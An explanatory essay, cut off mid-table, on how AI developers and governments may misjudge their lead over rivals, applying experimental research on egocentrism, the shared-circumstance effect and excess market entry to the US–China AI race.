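# How AI developers and governments misjudge their position relative to rivals

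## What it means to misjudge a position among rivals

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate and support them, base many of their decisions on whether they believe they are ahead of their rivals, level with them or behind. In November 2026 the American president, Donald Trump, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails on AI, as long as they did not leave his country in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Later that month, he told other leaders at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he has repeatedly warned that international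 governance of AI could hold his country back in its race with China.

An international rule would bind China as well, at least on paper. If it slowed both countries equally, neither would gain on the other. Trump may still have sound reasons to see the rule as a handicap. He may expect China to ignore it, or think that the leading country has the most to lose from any slowdown. But he may also be thinking mostly about the rule's effect on the United States. Experiments in psychology have found that people judging their chances in a competition tend to focus on their own side, so an obstacle that everyone faces feels to them like a disadvantage.

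AI developers and governments may overestimate or underestimate how much common limits affect them compared with their rivals. A government that wrongly thinks a common rule would set it back against its rivals will refuse the rule. The opposite error is to mistake an opportunity that is easy for everyone for a private advantage, which can draw more companies into a market than it can profitably support. No published study appears to have measured this bias inside an AI company or a government, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of experiments, many of them on students, and cases where an actor's beliefs can be compared with better measurements.

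### Positions, constraints and biases

An actor's relative position is how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals on a stated measure, such as the capability of its models or the computing power it owns. People often state it as a lead in months, meaning the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead over China at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The choice of measure matters because a lead can grow on one measure while staying the same on another. Suppose Chinese developers need six months, at their current speed, to reach the level that American models have now. If a common rule halves everyone's speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the American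 lead in time doubles to twelve months.

A shared constraint, such as a worldwide chip shortage, limits all competitors, while a targeted constraint is one that a competitor imposes on another. Business Standard described a targeted constraint in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), reporting that days before Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, his government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Such a measure is meant to change relative positions, so a Chinese developer who becomes more pessimistic about its position on hearing of it is probably right.

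A shared constraint seldom affects all rivals equally. *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003) gives the example of marching bands competing in severe cold. If the cold makes every band sound terrible, the best bands lose the most, because nobody can tell them from the others. A chip shortage could likewise do more harm to a developer that buys chips month by month than to one with a long supply contract.

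Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against others, and underplacement means ranking oneself too low. Windschitl and colleagues proposed two main sources for such errors in competitions. Egocentrism is giving more weight to what one knows about oneself than to what one knows about others. Focalism is giving more weight to evidence about the outcome one was asked about than to evidence about its alternatives. When a developer is asked "Will you win?", both lead it to focus on its own strengths and troubles. When the question is about a rival, they have opposite effects. If an analyst in Washington is asked "Will China catch up?", focalism would lead the analyst to give extra weight to evidence about China, while egocentrism would still lead the analyst to favour evidence about the United States.

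These tendencies lead to the shared-circumstance effect, in which competitors become more pessimistic about winning when they all face a difficulty and more optimistic when they all receive a benefit.

### Rank and absolute performance

People can misjudge their placement, meaning their rank among others, in one direction while misjudging their performance in the other. *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) attributes this to people having imperfect information about their own results and usually even less about other people's. Their estimate of their own score therefore moves only part of the way from what they expected beforehand to the truth, and their estimate of everyone else's score moves less.

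In an invented example, everybody expects to score 5 out of 10 on a test, but it turns out to be very hard and everybody scores 1. A typical candidate senses that it went badly and guesses 2 for herself but 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself. On a very easy test, where everybody scores 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her score and overplacing herself.

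The distinction between absolute performance and rank limits what counts as evidence that an AI developer or government has misjudged its position. A company that promises a model by June and delivers it in December has misjudged its absolute performance. The delay doesn't show that it misjudged its rank, since its rivals may have been delayed by just as much. Similarly, a government can correctly predict that a rule will slow its companies down but be wrong that they will lose their lead as a result.

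### A model of unequal weights

A simple formula captures the suspected error:

judged advantage = *a* × own strength − *b* × rival's strength

An accurate judge weights both strengths equally (*a* = *b*), while egocentrism or focalism makes *a* greater than *b*. The formula is a simplification, but it has some support. When Windschitl and colleagues asked students for their chances of winning a trivia game, the answers correlated far more strongly with the students' view of their own knowledge than with their view of their opponent's.

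Suppose developer A has a strength of 60 and developer B has a strength of 50, and that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.6 for both. A judges its advantage to be 60 − 0.6 × 50 = 30, and B judges its own to be 50 − 0.6 × 60 = 14. Now suppose either that a chip shortage takes 20 points from each developer or that a fall in chip prices gives each 20 points.

| | A's strength | B's strength | True difference (A − B) | Advantage as A judges it | Advantage as B judges it |
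|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| After an equal loss of 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 6 |
| After an equal gain of 20 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 38 | 22 |

The shortage lowers each developer's judged advantage by 8 points and the cheap chips raise it by 8, although the true difference stays the same. In general, an equal change of size *d* on both sides shifts each judgment by (*a* − *b*) × *d*, which is zero only when the weights *a* and *b* are equal.

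The levels in the table mean less than the changes, because they depend on where zero is set on the scale of strength. Suppose zero is the strength a developer needs to carry out its plans, and two developers are equally strong. If a shortage leaves both 20 points below zero, each arrives at −20 + 12, or −8, and concludes that it trails. If both are 20 points above zero, each arrives at +8 and concludes that it leads.

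A could also reach these numbers while weighing both sides equally, if it cannot see inside B. It knows that it has lost 20 points to the shortage, but it has only general expectations about B and cautiously puts B's loss at 12. A's judged advantage again falls by 8. Moore and Small favour an explanation of this kind, in which people reason sensibly from better information about themselves than about others. The resulting belief is still wrong, but correcting it requires better information about B, whereas an A with unequal weights may already have that information and give it too little attention.

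Moore and Small also objected to the usual evidence for unequal weights, which is that people's rankings of themselves vary with their opinion of themselves and hardly at all with their opinion of others. If every student in a class knows both her own height and the class average exactly, their estimates of the average are identical, so only their own heights can explain why one student calls herself tall and another short. A researcher would conclude that the students considered only themselves, even though they had made no mistake. The objection has less force against the trivia experiment, where each student rated one particular opponent on 30 subjects and the ratings of the opponent varied.

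### When a change of belief shows an error

In a contest with exactly one winner, the competitors' true chances add up to one, so a shared difficulty can move chances from one competitor to another but cannot lower all of them. Suppose that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. Before the shortage, A has 60 of the 110 points, or about 55%, and B has about 45%. Afterwards, A has 40 of 70, or about 57%, and B has about 43%. Although the shortage took the same number of points from both, B's pessimism is correct and A should be slightly more hopeful.

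Bias can be detected in a group without knowing anyone's true chances. Suppose four developers each put their chance of winning at 25%, and after a shortage each puts it at 15%. Their estimates now add up to 60%, while their true chances still add up to 100%, so at least one developer has made an error, though the test cannot identify which. Windschitl and colleagues acknowledged that their own data had the same limit, since the bias was clear in the group but they could not pick out which individual answers were mistaken.

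The sum holds only if there is one winner. Trump has described AI this way. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Others doubt that AI is such a contest. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a discussion from the think tank Brookings, covers the two countries' differing strategies. If the two governments want different things from AI, both could succeed or both could fail by their own standards, and their chances of success need not add up to any particular total.

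The sum must also include every competitor. Two American companies may both be right to lower their estimates of their chances of winning after a new American law, if Chinese companies gain what they lose. The estimates must also be about winning, because a power shortage may delay everyone, and every developer can then be right to become less confident of reaching some goal by 2028.

A similar check applies when a gap can be measured but there is no finishing line, because if the United States is six months ahead of China on some measure, China must be six months behind. If officials in both countries sincerely believe their own country is behind on that measure, at least one group is wrong. The public record seldom shows what all competitors believed at the same moment. More often it contains a statement from only one of them, whose pessimism may be correct.

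### What to ask of each case

Single statements therefore need other checks. The first is to establish what the actor believed, in its own words, and which measure the belief was about. In September Trump said that the United States was ahead, and in November he warned that it could fall to second place. The statements are compatible because the first described the present and the second described what regulation might do.

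The next step is to find out what the best measurement showed. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot claimed that its new model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, countered the claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. An outside test is better evidence than a developer's claim, provided it measures what the claim was about. A measurement made years later can show that a belief was false without showing that it was unreasonable when the actor formed it.

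It is also unclear whether the constraint was really shared. Trump's worry about guardrails assumes that China has none. If that were true, an American rule would burden only the United States, and the fear of falling behind would need no psychological explanation. His objection to international rules is a better candidate for the bias, though only if China would obey them. President Xi Jinping was publicly calling for cooperation on safety at the time, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

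Last, incentives or missing information may explain a mistaken claim just as well as bias. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). It urged tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it competes with the companies the controls would hold back, so its public alarm is weak evidence of what its managers privately think about their position.

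These explanations have different implications, so it is sometimes possible to tell them apart. A claim made for effect should be stronger in public than in internal documents, whereas a bias should appear in both. A company that pleads weakness to win government help has reason to do so in good times and bad, while a company subject to the shared-circumstance effect should grow more confident when conditions improve for everyone. If an actor misjudges its rivals only because it lacks information, the error should shrink once it has good information about them.

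## Experiments on obstacles that all competitors share

Windschitl and colleagues tested for the shared-circumstance effect in six experiments, all on American university students. They began with grades, which some large courses give out in fixed proportions. Students in these courses compete for a limited share of As, so a hard exam cannot lower everyone's chance of getting one.

In the first experiment, 46 students imagined being average members of such a class shortly before the final exam. One group read that the professor had fallen behind and would use the planned review sessions to teach new material. A second group read that the professor had dropped the last unit and would hold extra reviews, and a third read neither. Students who lost their reviews expected to finish at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 68th for those who had no news and the 71st for those with extra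 reviews. On the three measures combined, the bad news significantly lowered students' confidence, but the good news did not significantly raise it.

The second experiment found the effect in both directions. 89 students rated how each of 19 events would affect their chance of finishing in the top half of a class, from −3 (greatly hurt) to +3 (greatly help). Seventy thought that a graduate-level final exam for the whole class would hurt their chance, 2 thought it would help and 17 expected no difference. The average rating was −1.42, almost as low as the −1.51 for losing one's textbook the night before the exam, which would harm nobody else.

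A graduate-level exam might harm some students more than others, but adding ten points to everyone's score cannot change anyone's rank. Even so, 45 of the 89 students said the extra points would help them finish in the top half. Another 42 correctly said the points would make no difference, but 29 of them still expected the graduate-level exam to hurt them. Most of the students who recognised that the extra points were a shared circumstance therefore missed that the exam was one too, which was less obvious.

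### Trivia games against one opponent

Windschitl and colleagues had 50 students compete in pairs at trivia, to rule out the possibility that students might neglect a whole class of rivals simply because a crowd is hard to picture. After a five-minute conversation, each student judged the chance of beating the other in 30 possible categories. Half were easy, such as fast food chains, and half were hard, such as baroque music. Every category would have exactly one winner, so the two opponents' true chances had to average 50%. Among students who answered in percentages, the average was 63% for easy categories and 19% for hard ones, including 7% for home insurance. All 50 students were more confident about the easy categories than the hard ones.

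Either egocentrism or focalism could produce these answers. To separate the two, the fourth experiment had 160 students prepare for the same game, but half judged their opponent's chances instead of their own.

If egocentrism were the only cause, a student who knew a lot about television sitcoms would think about her own knowledge whether she was judging her own chances or her opponent's. She would rate her opponent's chances lower in easy categories than in hard ones, and the difference would be as large as when she rated her own chances. If focalism were the only cause, she would think about her opponent's knowledge when asked about his chances, and she would rate them higher in easy categories than in hard ones. The students' answers fell between these two predictions.

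| Whose chance of winning students judged | Easy categories | Hard categories | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 55.0% | 24.8% | +30.2 points |
| Their opponent's | 47.9% | 57.0% | −9.1 points |

The negative gap in the second row means that students were still thinking mostly about themselves. It is much smaller than the gap in the first row, so the wording of the question mattered too. If egocentrism and focalism simply add up when the question is about oneself and partly cancel out when it is about the opponent, egocentrism would account for about 20 points and focalism for about 10, though they may not combine so neatly.

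Students recognized that the hard categories were hard for their opponents too. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own knowledge of these categories at 2.1 and their opponent's at 2.5. Despite this small difference, they gave themselves only a 25% chance of winning. In the easy categories, they rated their own knowledge at 4.9 and their opponent's at 5.0, yet they gave themselves a 55% chance.

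### Friends, strangers and poker bets

Knowing the opponent reduced the effect. In the fifth experiment, 54 students imagined playing the trivia game against either a stranger they had recently seen or a friend they knew well. Against a stranger, they gave themselves a 62% chance of winning in easy categories and about 31% in hard ones. Against a friend, the figures were 56% and 45%. The gap fell by about two thirds, from 32 points to 11, but remained statistically significant.

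In the sixth experiment, which measured behaviour, 97 students played poker in small groups, betting chips. In half of the hands, the threes, nines and one-eyed jacks were wild, so the holder could treat them as any card. Wild cards strengthen everybody's hand but leave the average chance of winning unchanged. With wild cards, students bet 23% more chips in odd-numbered hands and 29% more in even-numbered ones.

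Some players may have failed to realise how ordinary a good hand becomes when almost a fifth of the deck is wild, but that can't explain why they also bet more before seeing their cards. Players who described themselves as experienced were just as susceptible as the rest.

### The case that people are being sensible

People can reasonably rely less on information about a rival when it is uncertain. Moore and Small ran three experiments to test their own explanation, which is that people reason sensibly but know more about themselves than about others.

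In one experiment, 255 people, mostly students, took either an easy or a hard ten-question quiz. Beforehand, they expected similar scores for themselves and for others. Those who took the easy quiz scored 8.5 on average, and afterwards guessed 8.3 for themselves and 8.1 for others. Those who took the hard quiz scored 1.4, and guessed 2.6 for themselves and 3.5 for others. Even someone who believed these guesses and gave them equal weight would expect to lose the hard quiz. On the easy quiz, the difference between the two guesses was small and fell just short of statistical significance.

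Moore and Small then asked 251 students to guess the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds in the easy version or 4 pounds in the hard one. The students had little idea how well they had done. To vary what they knew, Moore and Small told each student in one group their own score, told a second group the average score of earlier participants, and told a third group nothing.

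Moore and Small measured how far students placed themselves above average on the easy version and below average on the hard one. The effect was 0.4 points for students who learned neither score, 1.3 for those who knew only their own, and −0.3, a slight reversal, for those who knew only how others had done. When students in the last group estimated their own and others' scores separately, the effect disappeared, because they thought they had beaten the average by about half a point on both versions.

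In the third experiment, 113 volunteers saw one stranger's completed quiz and then compared that person with another stranger who had taken the same quiz. They judged the person whose answers they had seen to be better on an easy quiz and slightly worse on a hard one. So the same pattern can appear when people aren't judging themselves, as long as they know more about one competitor than the other.

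*The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons* (Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues, 2008) provides further support. In one study, 35 students rated how often they did various things compared with the typical student, on a scale from −4 to +4. They put themselves 1.2 points above the typical student for common private activities, such as thinking about a loved one, but only 0.65 points above for common public activities, such as wearing jeans, where they could see what others did. For rare activities, it made no difference whether they were public or private. In another study, students imagined commanding an army and had either a little or a lot of information about the enemy. Across the paper's three studies, knowing more about the other side reduced the bias without eliminating it.

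Differences in information cannot explain all of these results. A student can see that ten extra points for everyone will leave the ranking unchanged without knowing anything about her classmates. Differences in information also cannot explain why students in the trivia game answered so differently when asked about their opponent, since both groups knew equally little about the person they would play.

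Moore and Small also found some unequal weighting in their own data. By their calculation, participants in the first quiz should have given the other person's score about 80% of the weight they gave their own. They gave it 74% when they estimated the difference in points, but only 39% when they rated themselves on a vaguer scale from "well below average" to "well above average".

### How much of the egocentrism was excessive

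If some egocentrism is sensible, the next step is to find out how much people show beyond that. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, did this by fitting a formula to each student's answers:

judged chance of winning = λ × own ÷ (own + rival) + (1 − λ) × own ÷ (own + *K*)

"Own" and "rival" are the scores the student expects for herself and her opponent. *K* is a general standard of performance, for which the researchers used the student's average expected score across all categories. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where the student compares her score only with the general standard, to 1, where she compares it only with her rival's.

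Suppose a student expects both players to score 2 in a hard category and her average expected score is 4. She puts her chance at 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, if λ is 1, and at 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, if λ is 0. With a λ of 0.22, the average in their first study, she puts it at 37%.

The researchers then calculated the λ that would have made each student's judgments best match their actual wins and losses. A student whose own λ was lower than this was too egocentric. The researchers repeated the exercise in three competitions that gave students increasing insight into their opponents. The first was a trivia quiz against a stranger. In the other two, players had 30 seconds to name as many items as they could in a category, such as planets or tool brands. Before one of these naming games, players also said aloud how good they would be at each category and why.

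| Competition | Average λ students used | Average λ that predicted best | Too egocentric | Not egocentric enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia quiz | 0.22 | 0.34 | 37% | 26% |
| Naming game | 0.33 | 0.73 | 73% | 20% |
| Naming game after players described their abilities aloud | 0.57 | 0.84 | 79% | 14% |

Each row describes only about 30 students, and the excess in the trivia quiz was not statistically significant. The students sensibly gave their opponents more weight when they knew more about them. Ignoring an opponent did little harm when students knew almost nothing about that opponent, but most students underused useful information once they had it.

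How much this error matters depends on what the judgment is used for. In the ordinary naming game, the correlation between students' judged chances and their results was 0.38, and the best λ would have raised it only to 0.45. Students could therefore tell which categories they were more likely to win almost as well as they could have with the best λ. But they misjudged the overall level of their chances, and were too optimistic about easy categories and too pessimistic about hard ones. Similarly, a company could know which of its products had the best prospects and still be too pessimistic about all of them during a shortage.

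Other students in the same studies read a strongly worded warning that most people neglect their competitors' strengths and weaknesses. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues measured the shared-circumstance effect as the correlation between how easy a category was and how confident students were of winning it. The warning lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.42 in the trivia quiz and from 0.50 to 0.33 in the ordinary naming game. In the competition where players had already described their abilities aloud, the correlation was 0.32 with or without the warning. The warning did not make students better at telling which categories they would win in any of the three competitions. The researchers suspected that students had overcorrected, giving up sensible caution about uncertain information as well as excessive caution.

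### Learning from repeated competition

Competitors often face the same rivals again and can see how they did. *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008) tested whether this corrects the bias. In the first study, pairs of students played three rounds of trivia with new categories each time. Some students saw both players' scores after every round, and their gap in confidence between easy and hard categories was 36 points at the start and 34 in the last round.

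The researchers then made learning easier by repeating the same categories. Three rounds lowered the gap only from 26 points to 21. In the fourth study, 54 students played six rounds with the same two categories, fast food chains and films of the 1950s, and the gap fell from about 25 points to 9. Most of the change came from the hard category, where students' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 34% to 46%. When the researchers then asked the students how they would do against the same opponent in ten new categories, the gap rose to 37 points.

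The students had apparently learned something about their opponent's knowledge of old films, but not that hard questions are hard for both players. Rose and Windschitl thought that feedback had mainly made the students more confident in their view of the opponent's knowledge of those two categories, so the students gave that view more weight. This fits the information explanation. It also means the improvement lasted only while the conditions stayed the same.

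Students learned faster, and what they learned carried over better, when they could see a shared difficulty affect both competitors. Fifty students competed in pairs at throwing objects onto a target on the floor. Each pair had one object that was easy to aim, such as a beanbag, and one that was hard, such as a paper plate. Before the first round, students were 18 points more confident with the easy object. The gap fell to 11 points after one round and to 7 by the sixth. For a further round with new objects it was 8 points, so this time the bias did not return to its original level.

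Anyone who sees a paper plate veer off course can tell that the plate is the cause and that it will veer for the next thrower too, whereas a wrong answer about baroque music doesn't show why the question was hard. The students had also taken two practice throws with each new object in front of their opponents, which may have made the last prediction easier.

### From students to organisations

Nearly all of these participants were students who made their judgments alone, in a single session and with little at stake. None of the experiments tested a company, a ministry or an intelligence service, and the closest they came to testing expertise was asking students how much poker they had played. Windschitl and colleagues expected some real competitors to understand shared conditions well. For example, a small cyclist may welcome a headwind because it slows larger riders more. Hardly any of their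 participants reasoned this way about a hard exam.

An organisation can employ analysts to study its rivals, and the results for friends and for repeated games suggest that this should reduce the error. But the analysts need information about the shared difficulty itself. An AI developer can look up a rival's scores on public tests and still know very little about how long the rival is waiting for chips, whereas its own delays come up regularly in planning meetings.

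Specialisation could also create the opposite error. Moore and Small's volunteers made more extreme judgments about whichever stranger they knew more about. Intelligence analysts who know a foreign AI programme better than their own country's may therefore exaggerate how much a shortage hurts the foreign programme and how much cheap chips help it.

Organisations can also change the questions they ask. A government that asks only whether its own companies will keep their lead is repeating the kind of question that produced the 30-point gap in the trivia game. It could have a second team estimate the rivals' chances and check whether the estimates add up to 100%. It would also do better to ask for the difference on a stated measure than to ask who is ahead, because people neglected their rivals much more on vague scales.

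The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Moore and Small gave participants in their first quiz four dollars to divide between a bet on beating the other person and a bet on losing. Participants put $2.63 on winning after an easy quiz and $1.89 after a hard one, so a small amount of real money did not remove the pattern. Far larger stakes might make an organisation more careful, but they might also encourage pessimism, since an agency that warns of falling behind may receive a bigger budget.

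Two differences between the laboratory and government remain untested. Windschitl and colleagues suspected that the effect fades over hours or days, as competitors start to consider how a new difficulty affects the other side. If so, a government that deliberates for months should be less prone to it than a student who answers at once. They also left open whether competitors are more alert to the other side's difficulties in contests such as football or war, where one side succeeds directly at the other's expense. Developing AI models is closer to a trivia quiz, because each company works largely on its own and compares results afterwards.

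The researchers also inferred that competitors who think mainly about their own side may resist a rule that restricts everyone, such as tighter limits on campaign finance, and welcome one that helps everyone, such as permission to wear faster swimsuits. The experiments did not test this directly, but the throwing game suggests that governments would judge a common limit on AI development more accurately if each could see it slowing the other.

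## Experiments on entering a crowded market

Students in most of the experiments above judged their chances in a contest they could not avoid, but companies can stay out of a market. Many still enter and fail. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) cites figures showing that 61.5% of new American manufacturing plants had left the market after five years. Founders seem to expect to do better. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, discussed in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence* (Grieco and Hogarth, 2004), 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% thought businesses like theirs had such good odds.

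Excess entry occurs when more competitors enter a market than can profit in it. A high failure rate does not prove that founders misjudged their rivals, because some may plan to make a quick profit and leave, and others may knowingly accept poor odds for a small chance of a fortune. Researchers have therefore set up markets in the laboratory, where they control the prizes and can calculate what each person would have earned by choosing differently.

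### The Camerer–Lovallo game

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) describes the best-known of these markets. Each session had 12 to 16 players. At the start of each round, they learned the market's capacity, *c*, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and then all decided at the same time whether to enter. A player who stayed out kept a stake of $10. The *c* highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with more going to those ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. When *c* was 4, the prizes were $20, $15, $10 and $5.

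As long as at least *c* players enter, their combined profit is:

total profit = 50 − 10 × (number of entrants − *c*)

When the capacity *c* is 2 and 8 players enter, two share $50 and the other six lose $10 each, so the group loses $10 overall. Entrants break even as a group when their number exceeds the capacity by five, which means 7 entrants when *c* is 2. If more enter, the group would have done better not to enter at all.

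Chance determined the players' ranks in 12 rounds, and in another 12 the ranks depended on skill at solving puzzles or answering a quiz on sports and current events. The players took the test only after making all their entry decisions, so they were betting on their ability without knowing their scores. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling could not explain a difference between the two kinds.

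Average total profit per round was $16.87 when ranks were random and −$1.56 when they depended on skill. Each additional entrant lowered total profit by $10, so nearly two more players entered per round when ranks depended on skill. This moved entry from below the break-even point to slightly above it.

### Neglecting who else has chosen to compete

The losses came from half of the sessions. In four of the eight, players had signed up knowing that skill would count, and the invitation had said that very good players might earn a considerable sum. Their total profit averaged about $14 per round when ranks were random, but they lost more than $13 per round when ranks depended on skill. In the other four sessions, where players had no such notice, skill ranking reduced average total profit only from $19.79 to $10.83 per round. Skill ranking therefore added about 2.7 entrants per round in the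 sessions with advance notice and 0.9 in the others.

Suppose a student knows more about sport than 80% of the people on her campus. She can reasonably expect to rank near the top of a group that came for an unspecified experiment, but she may be only average among people who signed up because they thought they were good at sports quizzes, so she should enter less readily against them. The players in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment entered more readily against such self-selected rivals. Camerer and Lovallo called this error reference-group neglect, which means failing to allow for how good the others who chose to compete also think they are.

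Players could also have entered too often because they did not foresee how many others would enter. To separate the two errors, Camerer and Lovallo asked every player to forecast the number of entrants in each round. From a forecast of *F* entrants, they calculated how much the player expected the average entrant to earn:

expected average profit = [50 − 10 × (*F* − *c*)] ÷ *F*

With a capacity of 2 again, a player who forecasts 5 entrants expects the average entrant to earn (50 − 30) ÷ 5 = $4, so she can sensibly enter without thinking she is better than anyone else. If 8 players then enter, she misjudged how many would enter. A player who forecasts 8 entrants expects the average one to lose $1.25, so if she enters to make money, she must believe she will rank above the average entrant.

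If players had failed to foresee the crowd, their forecasts should have implied good profits for the average entrant in the skill rounds, whereas players who were overconfident about their rank should have entered even when their own forecasts implied poor profits. Camerer and Lovallo found that most players' forecasts of the number of entrants were unbiased, and concluded that overconfidence was the main cause of the excess entry. A company can likewise know how many rivals it has and still misjudge how good they are.

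### A replication that found little

Six of the original eight sessions had only male players. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the game with equal numbers of men and women. In New Zealand, the players were 118 students, ranked by how well they did on mazes or a quiz about sports and current events. In the Czech Republic, they were 112 students, ranked by how well they added numbers, a task at which men and women had done equally well in earlier research.

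The table shows how far total profit per round fell when skill replaced chance. The figures are in units of one lost stake ($10, or 100 Czech crowns), so each roughly equals the number of extra entrants.

| Experiment | Players with no notice that skill would count | Players who signed up knowing it would |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | 0.1 | 0.5 |
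| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Across all sessions, neither replication found a statistically significant effect of skill ranking or a significant difference between the two groups of players. The New Zealand replication found a weak effect when the researchers excluded the two maze sessions, which were not strictly comparable with each other. The markets were also not overcrowded on average. Even in the skill rounds, the New Zealand players made an average total profit of about $26, so there was room for more entrants.

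Women in New Zealand behaved differently from the men in the original study. Those who had signed up for a test of skill entered in 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for those who had received the ordinary invitation. The first group scored lower on the quiz than the men who had signed up, so their caution was sensible.

But the presence of women is probably not the whole explanation, because the men did not reproduce the original result either. Men who had signed up for a test of skill entered in 48% of their decisions and other men in 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ranking by skill also did not raise entry more among men than among women. Danková and Servátka suggested other possible reasons, including that the studies took place in different countries and two decades apart, and that two of the original sessions used MBA students.

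The replication was also a weak test of reference-group neglect. In both countries, players who had signed up for a test of skill scored no better than the others, so there was no stronger group of rivals for them to overlook. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so nobody can check whether their invitation attracted better players.

The original evidence is weaker than the number of rounds suggests, because the same dozen or so people made all the decisions in a session, and seeing how many had entered one round could influence their choices in the next. A few unusually bold groups could have produced much of the effect. Reference-group neglect remains a plausible explanation for how people choose to compete, but the game alone does not show how common it is.

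### Other reasons to enter

Grieco and Hogarth proposed an alternative explanation of Camerer and Lovallo's results, which is that people may prefer to bet on their own skill even when they do not overestimate it. Most people avoid ambiguous gambles, in which they do not know the odds, but earlier research had found that they often choose them in fields where they feel competent. A football expert, for instance, may prefer betting on a match to betting on a random draw. Betting on one's own skill by entering a market is an ambiguous gamble of this kind.

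Grieco and Hogarth gave 60 students a test of 20 general knowledge and logic questions. Half got an easy version with two possible answers to each question, and half got a hard version with five. Eight students then left rather than risk losing money. The other 52 made six choices between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and an ambiguous one, in which the chance of winning equalled the student's percentile on the test. A control group faced the same choices but was told only that the ambiguous odds were unknown.

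Students whose odds depended on their test results chose the ambiguous gamble 47% of the time, compared with 33% for the control group. Those who took the hard test overestimated their scores by 2.4 answers on average, and those who took the easy test underestimated theirs by 1.8, but the two groups chose the ambiguous gamble about equally often. Grieco and Hogarth concluded that feeling competent drew people to the gamble and overconfidence did not.

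Grieco and Hogarth's conclusion goes too far, because they measured overconfidence about the number of correct answers, while the gamble paid out according to rank. When asked afterwards about their rank in the group, students gave estimates that implied an average 58% chance of winning. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to prefer the ambiguous gamble to a 50% chance, even without a liking for ambiguity. The students' actual average was also 58%, because weaker students had left. When Grieco and Hogarth removed the eight highest scorers to bring it down to 50%, the remaining students still chose the ambiguous gamble more often than the control group did. But these students may have believed their chances were better than 50%.

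The experiment offers further evidence that people confuse performance with rank. After making their choices, students learned how many questions they had answered correctly, but not how anyone else had done, and then chose again. Students who had taken the hard test cut their ambiguous choices from 3.2 out of six to 1.7, while those who took the easy test raised theirs from 2.6 to 3.8.

Grieco and Hogarth regarded this as reference-group neglect, because a score alone does not show a student's rank. Any one student could reasonably take a disappointing score as a sign of a low rank, but the group's average rank could not fall. The students' reaction resembles the shared-circumstance effect.

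Excess entry can also occur when skill plays no role. Laferrière and colleagues had 154 students play an entry game in groups of 14. Players who stayed out received 45 units of the game's currency. In one version the entrants split the market equally, and in the other a random draw gave all of it to one entrant. With five entrants, for example, the market was worth 190 units, so each entrant received either 38 units or a one-in-five chance of 190.

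The average return was the same in both versions and fell below 45 once a fourth player entered. If players had cared only about their average return, between 3 and 3.8 of them would have entered per round. Instead, 4.4 entered when entrants divided the market and 6.1 when the winner took everything. Laferrière and colleagues found that the difference between the versions fitted a known tendency to give too much weight to small chances of large prizes. Players' failure to foresee other entrants, belief that they could influence the draw, and love of winning did not explain it.

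Camerer and Lovallo offered the same prizes in the chance rounds and the skill rounds, so the appeal of a large prize cannot explain the difference in entry between them. But in a real industry where one company might take most of the profits, that appeal could draw in too many competitors even if all of them judged their rank correctly.

### Easy markets and hard markets

If people confuse performance with rank, we would expect them to crowd into some markets and avoid others. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What competition?*, studied company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company but decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups thought mainly about whether they were up to the task, and much less about how good their competitors would be. The experiment also varied how difficult the industry appeared. Too many participants entered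 when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard, according to a summary in the online chapter *Overconfidence*.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, examined this choice in more detail. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, each with ten math and logic puzzles. The participants, in groups of 40, then chose which quiz to compete on. One quiz had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize. A lottery among the people who chose each quiz decided its winner, and higher-ranked participants got more tickets.

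A prize twice as large can support twice as many competitors. Two thirds of the participants should therefore have chosen the quiz with the $90 prize, whether it was easy or hard.

| | Easy quiz carried $90 | Easy quiz carried $45 |
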